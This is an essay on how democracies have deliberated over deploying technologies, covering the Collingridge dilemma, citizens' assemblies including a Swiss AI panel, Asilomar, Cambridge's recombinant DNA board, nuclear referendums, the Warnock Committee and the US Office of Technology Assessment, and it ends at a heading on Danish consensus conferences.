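# Public deliberation on deploying powerful technologies: the record before AI, the case of social media, and early AI governance

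## The timing problem and the forms of public deliberation

Public deliberation is an organised process in which people hear evidence, exchange reasons and reach a judgment on a public question. For a new technology, the question is whether, when and on what terms to deploy it, which means releasing it for use outside the laboratory or company that made it. If no public body decides this, the developers and their first customers do.

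Since the 1970s, democracies have tried several ways of involving the wider public in decisions about powerful technologies, first over gene splicing and nuclear power, and later over genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence. People most often cite social media as the case where decisions came too late. Facebook grew from a student site in 2004 to a billion users in 2012, and most of the laws aimed at it came afterwards. But deciding early is also hard, because there is little evidence to go on.

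### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, of Aston University, gave the standard account of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know of them or foresee them while they can still change the technology. That is rare because early on, when a technology is easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. Once the effects are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

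Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996). In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. These effects are now well known but hard to remove, because other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment, though it is now more commonly called lock-in.

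Collingridge thought most people who tried to escape the dilemma put their effort into forecasting, which he considered hopeless. Under decision theory, a planner weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total, but a planner in 1908 could not even have listed the outcomes. Collingridge therefore turned to the other half of the dilemma and argued that, since mistakes are bound to happen, people should choose technologies and policies whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to undo. He called such decisions corrigible.

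Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, collect the practical advice that followed from this, which was to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small units to a few large ones, and to choose options with low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy is unknown. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power and the US space shuttle, among other projects. He also described how planners can lock a society in while believing they are being prudent. Energy planners who fear a shortage build extra capacity, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the rise in demand then seems to confirm the forecast.

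Corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy's main objection builds on this point. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it either, so a developer who follows Collingridge's advice cannot work out how much flexibility to pay for. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the rule, but not for a weaker form that Croy himself defends. Developers can sometimes predict a technology's effects to some degree, and the effects of the electric car were much easier to predict in 1990 than those of the car in 1908. When developers know little about the effects, they can at least include some correctable options among those they pursue.

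Past cases also suggest that the dilemma does not always hold. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Edward Parson reviews some forty years of cases and finds many that regulators handled well. Some involved new machines with familiar by-products, such as engine exhaust. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the dangers were rare and hard to calculate, but fairly few operators were involved, and they were competent enough to build in many layers of protection. (Parson grants that a few decades may be too short a time to judge rare disasters.) Control came late and with more conflict where scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm, as with the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Parson also expects trouble where the risk depends on how people use a product, such as the effect of smartphones and social media on adolescents, and where a technology has vague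 boundaries, as artificial intelligence does. If this classification is right, social media and artificial intelligence are both among the technologies for which early knowledge is hardest to get.

### Precaution and permissionless innovation

When a technology's effects are uncertain, the precautionary principle places the burden of proof largely on those who want to proceed. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) traces the principle's classic wording to a 1998 conference at the Wingspread centre in Wisconsin. The Wingspread statement called for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where science had not fully established cause and effect.

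Parson makes the best argument for this position. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, who will defend them, while the harms tend to arrive later and fall on everyone. Waiting for proof therefore gives the defenders time to organise. Parson would have regulators impose controls earlier and more widely, in some cases on research itself, and then tighten or loosen them as knowledge improves. He acknowledges that this would restrict some harmless work and move authority from elected bodies towards technical ones. Because of that shift in authority, precaution does not by itself give the public a larger say.

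The best-known advocate of the opposite default is the American policy analyst Adam Thierer. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He argues that rules written to prevent the worst cases also prevent the best ones, and that this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the products that were never made. He also holds that societies learn by trial and error and usually adapt. He does accept advance control for harms that are highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and mentions the possession of uranium and bazookas. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework for AI.

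Thierer and Collingridge both care about whether a mistake can be reversed, but they disagree about slow harms. Thierer counts a distant or unclear timeline as a reason against precaution, whereas Collingridge worried chiefly about harms that appear only after the technology has become hard to change. Which of them is right about a given technology is a factual question that depends on how fast lock-in sets in.

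*Radical Optionality* outlines a middle position for AI. Governments would build strong regulatory institutions now, with flexible powers and access to information, but hold off on most regulation. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. This resembles Collingridge's advice to keep options open, except that the state, rather than the technology, stays flexible. The technology may still become entrenched while the state prepares.

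### Who decides, and with what force

Collingridge wanted public debate about a technology to continue for as long as possible, including after deployment. But as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to determine who counts as affected or how those people could gain real influence over the decision. Democracies have various ways of involving the public, which differ considerably in who takes part.

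| Form | Who takes part | Force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Elected representatives | Binding until the legislature changes it |
| Referendum | Voters who turn out | Binding or advisory, depending on the constitution |
| Expert commission | Specialists whom a government or parliament appoints | Advice |
| Licensing body | Officials with statutory powers; the applicant supplies evidence | Binding on the applicant, often with conditions |
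| Lay review board | Residents without specialist training, whom a public authority appoints | Usually advice, which the authority may turn into a rule |
| Mini-public | People drawn by lottery to resemble the population | Advice, unless an authority has promised more |
| Open consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | Advice, with no duty on the government to agree |
| Courts after the fact | The parties, judges and sometimes a jury | Binding on the parties, and sometimes a precedent for others |

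A licensing body can stop a product before it is widely used. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test, and later let it return with more limited results. Thierer treats this as precaution blocking a useful service, but someone who takes Collingridge's side could cite the same order as a timely correction. Courts usually act later, because a claimant normally needs an injury to complain of. Judges therefore have much better evidence than early regulators had, but much less ability to change the technology.

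These forms can also be combined. In 1976 Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to review gene-splicing research and advise its elected council. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly recommended changing the country's abortion law but had no power to change it. Parliament then called a referendum, and voters made the binding decision in 2018.

### Sortition: a worked example

Sortition means choosing people for a public task by lottery, usually with some balancing to match the population. A mini-public is a small group chosen this way to deliberate on behalf of a larger public. Larger mini-publics, typically with 40 to 150 members who meet over several days, are called citizens' assemblies. The OECD had counted 733 deliberative processes of this general kind by October 2023, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes them. Most are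 one-off events, though Brussels and Paris now have permanent assemblies, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes.

Organisers normally select participants through two lotteries. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, gives figures for one example, a panel on AI that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. For the first lottery, the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex. Letters to those addresses invited people to fill in a questionnaire and say whether they would give up four days to take part.

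| Stage | People | University-level education | 8 to 10 on a left–right scale of 0 to 10 | From canton Vaud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters sent | 7,000 | | | |
| Questionnaires returned | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% | 17.3% |
| Volunteers | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% | 26.6% |
| Panel | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% | 22.5% |

About one in forty of the people invited volunteered, and the volunteers were better educated and less right-wing than those who only returned the questionnaire. The second lottery is meant to correct for this. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political position, then adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection so that the panel would match all the targets as closely as possible. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement by the same method. The panel had 19 women and 21 men. Eight members were under 30, eleven were 30 to 44, twelve were 45 to 59, and nine were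 60 or over.

The members were less representative by region. Nine came from Vaud and eight from Jura, which has about a tenth of Vaud's population. The EPFL AI Center attributes such gaps to chance, refusals and replacements. The organisers wanted balance across cantons, but their account of the weighted draw lists no target for it.

Many organisers use fixed quotas instead of adjusted odds. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 40-person panel that must include between 19 and 21 women. Quotas cover each trait separately, and *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that proportional numbers of women and of young people do not guarantee a proportional number of young women. A panel with 20 women and eight people under 30 can meet the quotas for both groups even if all eight young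 people are men.

Quotas also make the lottery unequal, because people from groups with few volunteers need better odds. The degree of inequality depends on the selection software. In one real case Flanigan and colleagues examined, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places, so equal odds would have given each person a 6.4% chance. An algorithm then in wide use gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less. The researchers' own method met the same quotas and gave everyone at least 2.6%.

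A panel of 40 is good at covering a range of views. If one person in ten holds a view, a purely random draw of 40 people will include at least one of them 98.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). If only one in a hundred holds it, the chance falls to 33%.

A 40-member panel is a poor way to measure how many people hold a view. The usual 95% margin of error for a simple random sample is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share holding the view and n is the sample size. With p at one half and n at 40, the margin is about 15 percentage points either way. If 24 of the 40 members (60%) vote for a ban, support in the population could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%, so the vote does not establish that a majority wants the ban. An opinion poll needs nearly 1,100 people to bring the margin down to three points.

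Even this is too favourable to the panel, because its members volunteered. The Swiss members voted regularly in popular votes, and the organisers suspected that the technical subject had deterred some people from replying. The panel had no quota for interest in politics or AI. By the end, the members had spent four days learning and arguing, so their views were no longer a sample of ordinary opinion. The exercise is meant to have this effect, because a panel offers evidence of what people might conclude if they had time to study the matter. The members' reasons therefore deserve more weight than the percentages.

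### Five tests

A well-selected panel can still achieve nothing, and so can a commission or a referendum. Five tests help to identify why: timing, representativeness, quality of information, mandate and uptake.

The timing of a public deliberation raises Collingridge's problem, which is whether people deliberated while they could still change the technology and whether they knew enough by then to say anything useful. In the survey before the Swiss panel, 87% of respondents had already used at least one AI tool. By then it was late to decide whether to release chatbots, but not to set terms on later systems.

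Representativeness is also an issue when participants are not chosen by lottery. In an expert commission, it depends on which disciplines and interests hold the seats, and in an open consultation, on who had the time or money to reply.

To inform assembly members, DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly* recommends equal time for invited speakers, a right for members to call their own experts, and at least four full days of meetings. New technologies complicate this because the people who know most about them often work for their developers. Collingridge thought experts tended towards optimism and served the large organisations that commissioned them.

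A mandate is the authority a body receives in advance, including what must happen to its conclusions. DemocracyNext wants the commissioning authority to promise publicly, before the start, to respond to the recommendations or act on them. *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI* records that in December 2025 the parliament of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia approved the topic of an assembly on public services and AI, on a motion from four parties. That gave the assembly political backing before it met. A university hosted the Swiss panel on AI, whose members could only hope that politicians would take an interest. Official backing can also be withdrawn. *Are citizens’ assemblies on the decline in an era of eroding democracy?* (Swissinfo, 2026) reports that the authorities in Geneva cancelled a long-planned assembly in early 2026, shortly before it was due to begin.

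Uptake, the extent to which those in power act on the recommendations, can be a misleading measure of a deliberation's success. A government may adopt a proposal that it had already planned, in which case the deliberation changed nothing. A legislature may also be right to reject the advice of a badly informed or lopsided panel.

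## Gene splicing, nuclear power and embryo research, 1973 to 1990

Gene splicing is a rare case of scientists halting part of their own research before anyone had put it to practical use. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at chosen points with enzymes and to join pieces from different species. They could then put the result, called recombinant DNA, into a bacterium, which copied it each time it divided. They mostly used a laboratory strain of *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, and some feared that an altered strain could escape and infect people.

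### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, faced this worry in 1971, when his laboratory was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By June 1973 new enzymes had made splicing much easier, and scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy put Berg in charge.

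In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter, now known as the Berg letter, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The letter also urged caution with other animal DNA, called for an international meeting, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write safety rules. The letter had no legal force, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Supporters of a pause in AI development have since cited it as a precedent.

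The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg drew up the final list of about 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The organisers limited the agenda to accidental hazards and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

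Even on safety, the participants disagreed sharply. One working group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, while another thought the existing rules for cancer viruses were enough for most work. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen in court if a laboratory worker fell ill. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement before outsiders stepped in. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg put it to a show of hands just before lunch. Only four or five people voted against it. One was Stanley Cohen, an inventor of gene splicing, who protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

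The agreement's central idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precaution.

| Level of risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and probably slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
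| Low | The organism is new but probably no more dangerous than its parent | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | The organism could well cause disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened host bacteria |
| High | The disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts |

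The weakened bacteria were the conference's main technical contribution, because an escape would matter much less if the strain could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants also agreed to keep deferring some experiments, including those with genes from highly dangerous microbes and those with more than ten litres of a culture that could make harmful products. They expected to revise these measures and wanted protection to be strictest at the start.

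The day after the conference, the new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate grades for the weakened bacteria. The guidelines did not bind private companies.

Critics have described Asilomar as scientists regulating themselves, and the record largely supports them. The people who wanted to do the experiments chose the participants, defined the hazards and wrote the rules. According to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, public interest groups took no part. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group, sent an open letter demanding public participation and a longer moratorium, but the conference never formally discussed it. The narrow agenda probably mattered even more than the choice of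 participants, because once the organisers had framed the issue as laboratory safety, the natural answer was better laboratories, and nobody had to consider what the technique was for.

Asilomar's defenders reply that it gave scientists time to study the risks. The strict rules stayed largely in place until the end of 1978, after a 1977 scientific meeting at Falmouth had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. Fredrickson directed NIH for most of this period and is not a neutral witness, but the sequence of events supports the reply. In Collingridge's terms the rules were corrigible, because excessive caution delayed some researchers by a few years and was easy to undo. The feared epidemics never came, though Fredrickson rightly warns against judging the conference by a fact nobody there could have known.

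Both sides can be right. Asilomar did very well on timing and well on information about accidents, but it failed on representativeness. It had no public mandate, yet its recommendations were adopted quickly because NIH controlled the money. It also gave people who had not been invited time to act, and the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used that time.

### The Cambridge review board

In early 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that the university had announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper without mentioning recombinant DNA. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and in June a cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* alerted Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old adversary of Harvard, to the dispute.

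Vellucci called a hearing for 23 June, which happened to be the day NIH released its guidelines. MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) records Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", by which he meant abbreviations that laypeople could not follow. Scheffler argues that the hearings had a lasting legal effect because Vellucci and the council treated the laboratory as a question of local public health, which brought it under powers that American cities already had.

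After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written at the time, says the moratorium covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether P3 research endangered the city.

The city manager, James Sullivan, had to decide who should sit on the board. In a letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutrals because he expected the two sides to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the dispute had begun among scientists and he doubted that he could find qualified ones without settled views.

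Sullivan instead appointed nine residents, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor and two former councillors. Cambridge Day reports that none had experience of biological research. But the board was not a random sample, and according to Scheffler, one member, the Tufts scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was already close to Science for the People.

The members worked like a jury. They heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. That is about three times as long as a four-day citizens' assembly allows. The process anticipated the Danish consensus conferences of the following decade, in which lay panels question experts.

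In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Dalton found in *DNA, Eventually* that scientists on both sides praised the board's work. George Wald, who opposed the research, said that the board had educated itself well and shown sober judgment. Matthew Meselson, who supported it, objected only to the rule that all P3 experiments use specially weakened bacteria. Daniel Hayes, who by then chaired the board, explained that NIH might one day move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the rule would place little burden on researchers.

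The council turned nearly all the advice into law on 7 February. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), each institution had to write a safety manual, test its organisms for antibiotic resistance, monitor its workers for escaped bacteria and report unusual illnesses. It also had to put at least one outside resident on its safety committee. A new city body, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, would review proposals and inspect laboratories. The city banned the most hazardous experiments, and violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the ordinance passed 9–0, with Vellucci voting for it after his proposal for a total ban failed.

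The board did more than approve what NIH had already decided. The council had split 5–4 the previous summer, and the mayor wanted to stop the research altogether, so the scientists could not count on a favourable outcome. David Baltimore of MIT, one of the Asilomar organisers, complained that the board's extra rules forbade research that NIH allowed. The moratorium, which lasted seven months after two extensions, was a burden mainly for MIT, since Harvard's new laboratory would not be ready until May or June.

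The board scored best overall of the bodies in these three cases. It met before the research had spread, took far more evidence than most panels do, and its advice became law within weeks. Its mandate was clear but narrow, and the board wrote that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering lay outside it. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA from the start, told the Crimson that the debate had focused almost entirely on accidents and ignored deliberate misuse.

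### What happened to the biotechnology industry

The ordinance nearly lapsed soon afterwards. By 1979 so many members had left the Biohazards Committee that it could not function, and Scheffler found that the council had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules in a later ordinance. The mistake was noticed in 1980 because Biogen, a young biotechnology company, asked about setting up in Cambridge.

One investor advised Biogen to go elsewhere. Its managers stayed in Cambridge partly because they needed to be near Harvard and MIT, and partly because the city had already had its fight over the technology and the neighbouring towns had not. The company accepted inspections and health monitoring but refused a full annual review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building. The council replaced the annual review with an annual inspection and passed the revised ordinance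 8–1 in 1981, with Vellucci against. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that companies also had to share the cost of enforcement.

The experience of a second company, the Genetics Institute, suggests that a lack of rules could make it harder for a company to open. It first chose Somerville, a city bordering Cambridge that had no ordinance. About 200 residents came to a public meeting, the aldermen refused a permit, and the company gave up the site. It then opened in Boston after another neighbourhood dispute, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. By then Vellucci had come to like the prospect of jobs and taxes. The company's chief executive recalled the mayor promising to attack him publicly while assuring him privately that he was welcome.

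Feldman and Lowe (2008) conclude in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, then the strictest in the country, ended up anchoring the industry in the city. Scheffler broadly agrees, and adds that lenders valued a city permit as a sign that neighbours would not later block a laboratory. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own. This is good evidence that strict rules did not drive the industry away, but weaker evidence that they attracted it, because Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies in any case and the San Francisco Bay Area built an equally famous industry with laxer local rules.

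The rules have lasted. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022) gives the text as revised in 1993, which still requires strict conformity with the NIH guidelines. The city's oversight committee also still exists, under a slightly different name.

### Voting on nuclear power after the money was spent

Austria put its decision on nuclear power to the whole electorate, but very late. Construction of its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, began in 1971, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. Protest grew during the 1970s, and in June 1978 Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, says the plant was by then finished and had all its permits, and recalls that the strongest argument for opening it was the money Austria would otherwise waste.

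Economists would object that a vote cannot recover money already spent. Suppose a plant costs C to build and R to run over its lifetime, and produces electricity worth B. Before construction, voters should approve it only if B is greater than C + R. Once it is built, they should approve it if B is greater than R. So a late vote favours approval even when everyone reasons correctly, because voters may be right to run a plant that was not worth building.

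Austrians nevertheless voted no on 5 November 1978. *The Year 1978*, a history on the plant's website, gives the result as 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 in favour, or 50.47% to 49.53%. Turnout was 64%. It is hard to say how many people were voting about nuclear power, because Kreisky had hinted at resignation if the plant lost, which gave opponents of the government a reason to vote no. He stayed in office, and his party increased its majority the next year.

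The result stopped the bill to start the plant, and in December parliament prohibited nuclear power stations. The owners still kept Zwentendorf ready for years, and according to the House of Austrian History's website, Kreisky and the next government looked into starting it. The shareholders agreed to liquidate the company in 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster a year later ended any remaining hope of opening the plant. *After the Referendum*, on the same website, puts the total cost of the plant, which never operated, at 14 billion schillings, or €1.02 billion, including upkeep and liquidation. A vote in 1971 could have avoided nearly all of this cost, which comes to about €135 for each of Austria's 7.5 million inhabitants.

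Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power on 23 March 1980, a year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had shaken confidence in reactors. The country had six reactors running and six more that were finished or under construction. Voters chose among three options, all of which included an eventual end to nuclear power.

| Option | What it proposed | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
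| Line 1 | Use up to twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allowed | 18.9% |
| Line 2 | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of major power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | No new reactors, and closure of the six in use within ten years | 38.7% |
| Blank | | 3.3% |

The political parties had designed the options to suit their own divisions, which made the result hard to interpret. Lines 1 and 2 together won 58%, a clear majority for completing the reactors. But no option allowed voters to keep nuclear power indefinitely, so the ballot could not show whether most Swedes wanted a phase-out. The referendum was only advisory. Parliament chose to close the last reactor by 2010, a date that had not appeared on the ballot.

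Sweden then brought all twelve reactors into service, and by the mid-1980s they supplied a large part of its electricity. This was the kind of lock-in Collingridge described. In 1997 parliament dropped the 2010 deadline, and the state closed only the two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 parliament voted narrowly to let owners replace old reactors with new ones. Owners later closed four more reactors, mainly because the plants were losing money, and in 2023 parliament removed the cap on the number of reactors.

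Both referendums were representative, since every voter could take part, but they were badly timed. Neither included a long, structured hearing of evidence like the Cambridge board's. They differed in how clear a mandate they gave. Austrians voted on a specific bill about a single plant, so parliament knew exactly what a no meant. Swedish politicians could decide for themselves what the vote required, and later politicians could revise that decision. Austria's decision was also easier to maintain because the country never came to depend on nuclear electricity. Keeping the ban cost much less than closing twelve working reactors would have cost Sweden.

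### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day rule

Britain was already using in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, when it had to decide on embryo research. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978. The procedure left some embryos over, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian, social workers and a single embryologist, Anne McLaren, so scientists were a small minority on this expert commission.

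The committee could not agree on when an embryo becomes a person, and Warnock came to think that evidence could not settle the question. In its 1984 report, the committee therefore considered how the law should treat embryos. It concluded that they deserved some protection, though less than a child or an adult, and recommended allowing licensed research on them for the first 14 days after fertilisation.

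The biological reason for choosing 14 days was the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about day 15 and marks where the body will form. Until then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to call it one particular individual, and many of its cells will become the placenta. It also has no nervous system and cannot feel pain. The committee wanted a precise limit to reassure the public, and Warnock liked to point out that everyone can count to fourteen. But the committee accepted that development is continuous and that biology alone did not determine the limit.

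The 14-day rule has a philosophical weakness. If an embryo has the same right to life as a child, 14 days is far too long, and if it has no such right until it can feel, the limit could be later. Three members of the committee opposed all embryo research, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. Warnock argued that a law for people who disagree about morality has to be one that most of them can accept. That is a reasonable defence of a law, but it does not show that 14 days is the right limit.

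Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research won its first major Commons vote by 238 to 66, and failed only because it ran out of time. The medical profession then set up a voluntary licensing body to show it could follow the proposed rules, and researchers campaigned hard. This fits Edward Parson's warning that delay gives a technology's defenders time to organise. Doctors also had more results to show by 1990, when they reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. That April the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit embryo research.

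The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence. It also made it a crime to keep one after 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever came first. The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and research projects. The chair and at least half of the other members had to come from outside medicine and embryo research. The HFEA gave Britain a permanent body that could apply the law to new cases, which neither referendum had provided.

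The Warnock Committee proposed its 14-day limit at a favourable time. In 1984 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for nearly that long, so the limit stopped no existing work and scientists gave up almost nothing by accepting it. Two research groups first came close in 2016. The limit then began to prevent experiments that researchers wanted to do, and in 2024 the regulator, the HFEA, proposed extending it to 28 days.

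Mitochondrial donation had by then tested the system in a different way. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from the mother. To avoid passing on a serious mitochondrial disease, doctors can move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg, or from a newly fertilised one, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondrial DNA to her own children. The 1990 Act, as amended in 2008, prohibited using the technique in treatment unless parliament approved specific regulations.

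The HFEA consulted the public in 2012 through workshops, a representative survey, public meetings and an open questionnaire, and in 2013 it reported general support for the technique. Opponents pointed out that respondents to the open questionnaire were much less favourable. The survey and workshops were better evidence of what the wider public thought, because the questionnaire attracted people with strong views, including organised religious groups.

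In February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48. The HFEA still had to license each clinic and approve each patient. It granted the first licence in 2017, to a clinic in Newcastle, whose doctors reported the births of eight children in 2025. Ministers had earlier planned to abolish the HFEA and hand its work to other regulators, but they dropped the plan in 2013.

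## Assessment offices, consensus conferences and the British debate on GM crops, 1972 to 2012

The Cambridge board and the Warnock Committee each dealt with one technology. Some democracies tried to make such inquiries routine through technology assessment, the systematic study, for a legislature or the public, of a technology's likely effects. The US Congress created an office of experts for this in 1972. Denmark gave part of the work to panels of ordinary citizens from 1987, and in 2003 Britain held a debate on genetically modified (GM) crops that anyone could join.

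### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to reduce its dependence on the executive branch for technical advice. Federal agencies proposed many of the technologies that Congress considered funding, and the agencies' own experts testified about them. In the 1972 debate over the office, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

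A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the two parties, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director. OTA's *The Assessment Process* describes how a study worked. The chair of a congressional committee usually requested the study, often together with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources and whether both parties were interested, and the board decided whether to go ahead. The research took one to two years. An advisory panel of experts and interested parties met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts, but its members did not have to agree. Outside experts then reviewed the text, and the board had to authorise its release.

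The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) set out options for Congress without recommending any of them. This gave it some protection from partisan attack, but it makes its influence hard to trace, because there are no recommendations to compare with what Congress did. Over its lifetime OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings. By the end it had about 200 staff and consulted nearly 5,000 outsiders a year.

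Most formal public participation in OTA's work came through organised groups. In a later report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove criticised OTA for failing to bring in the informed views of laypeople and for obscuring the value judgments in its work. OTA balanced the two parties carefully, but it had no equivalent of the residents on the Cambridge board.

Even the party balance took years to establish. By 1977 the first director had resigned, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over OTA. The board then stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper on missile defence, and OTA refused. Its supporters regard the refusal as proof of independence. The conservative Heritage Foundation praised OTA's quality controls in general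 but accused it of political bias on missile defence.

In 1995 a new Republican majority, which had promised to shrink the government, cut off OTA's funding, then about $21 million a year. Representative Ron Packard, who led the case for closure in the House, said that the office had done a good job but that other agencies could do the same work. Critics also complained that its reports often arrived after Congress had made its decision. Henry Hyde, another Republican, backed a plan to move the work to the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million, but it failed.

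The Federation of American Scientists attributes OTA's closure to a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress ever used the office. This is plausible, since only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. Most members could not, and so had little to lose if the office closed. But the complaints about OTA were old (a Democratic senator had accused it of duplication in 1979), and the change of majority better explains why Congress closed it in 1995.

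Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, took over part of OTA's role and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, then set up a larger science office. On 29 October 2026 five representatives from both parties introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, which would address the old complaint that OTA was too slow. But the bill specifies no funding, and similar bills have failed before (Will, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, 2026).

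### The Danish consensus conferences

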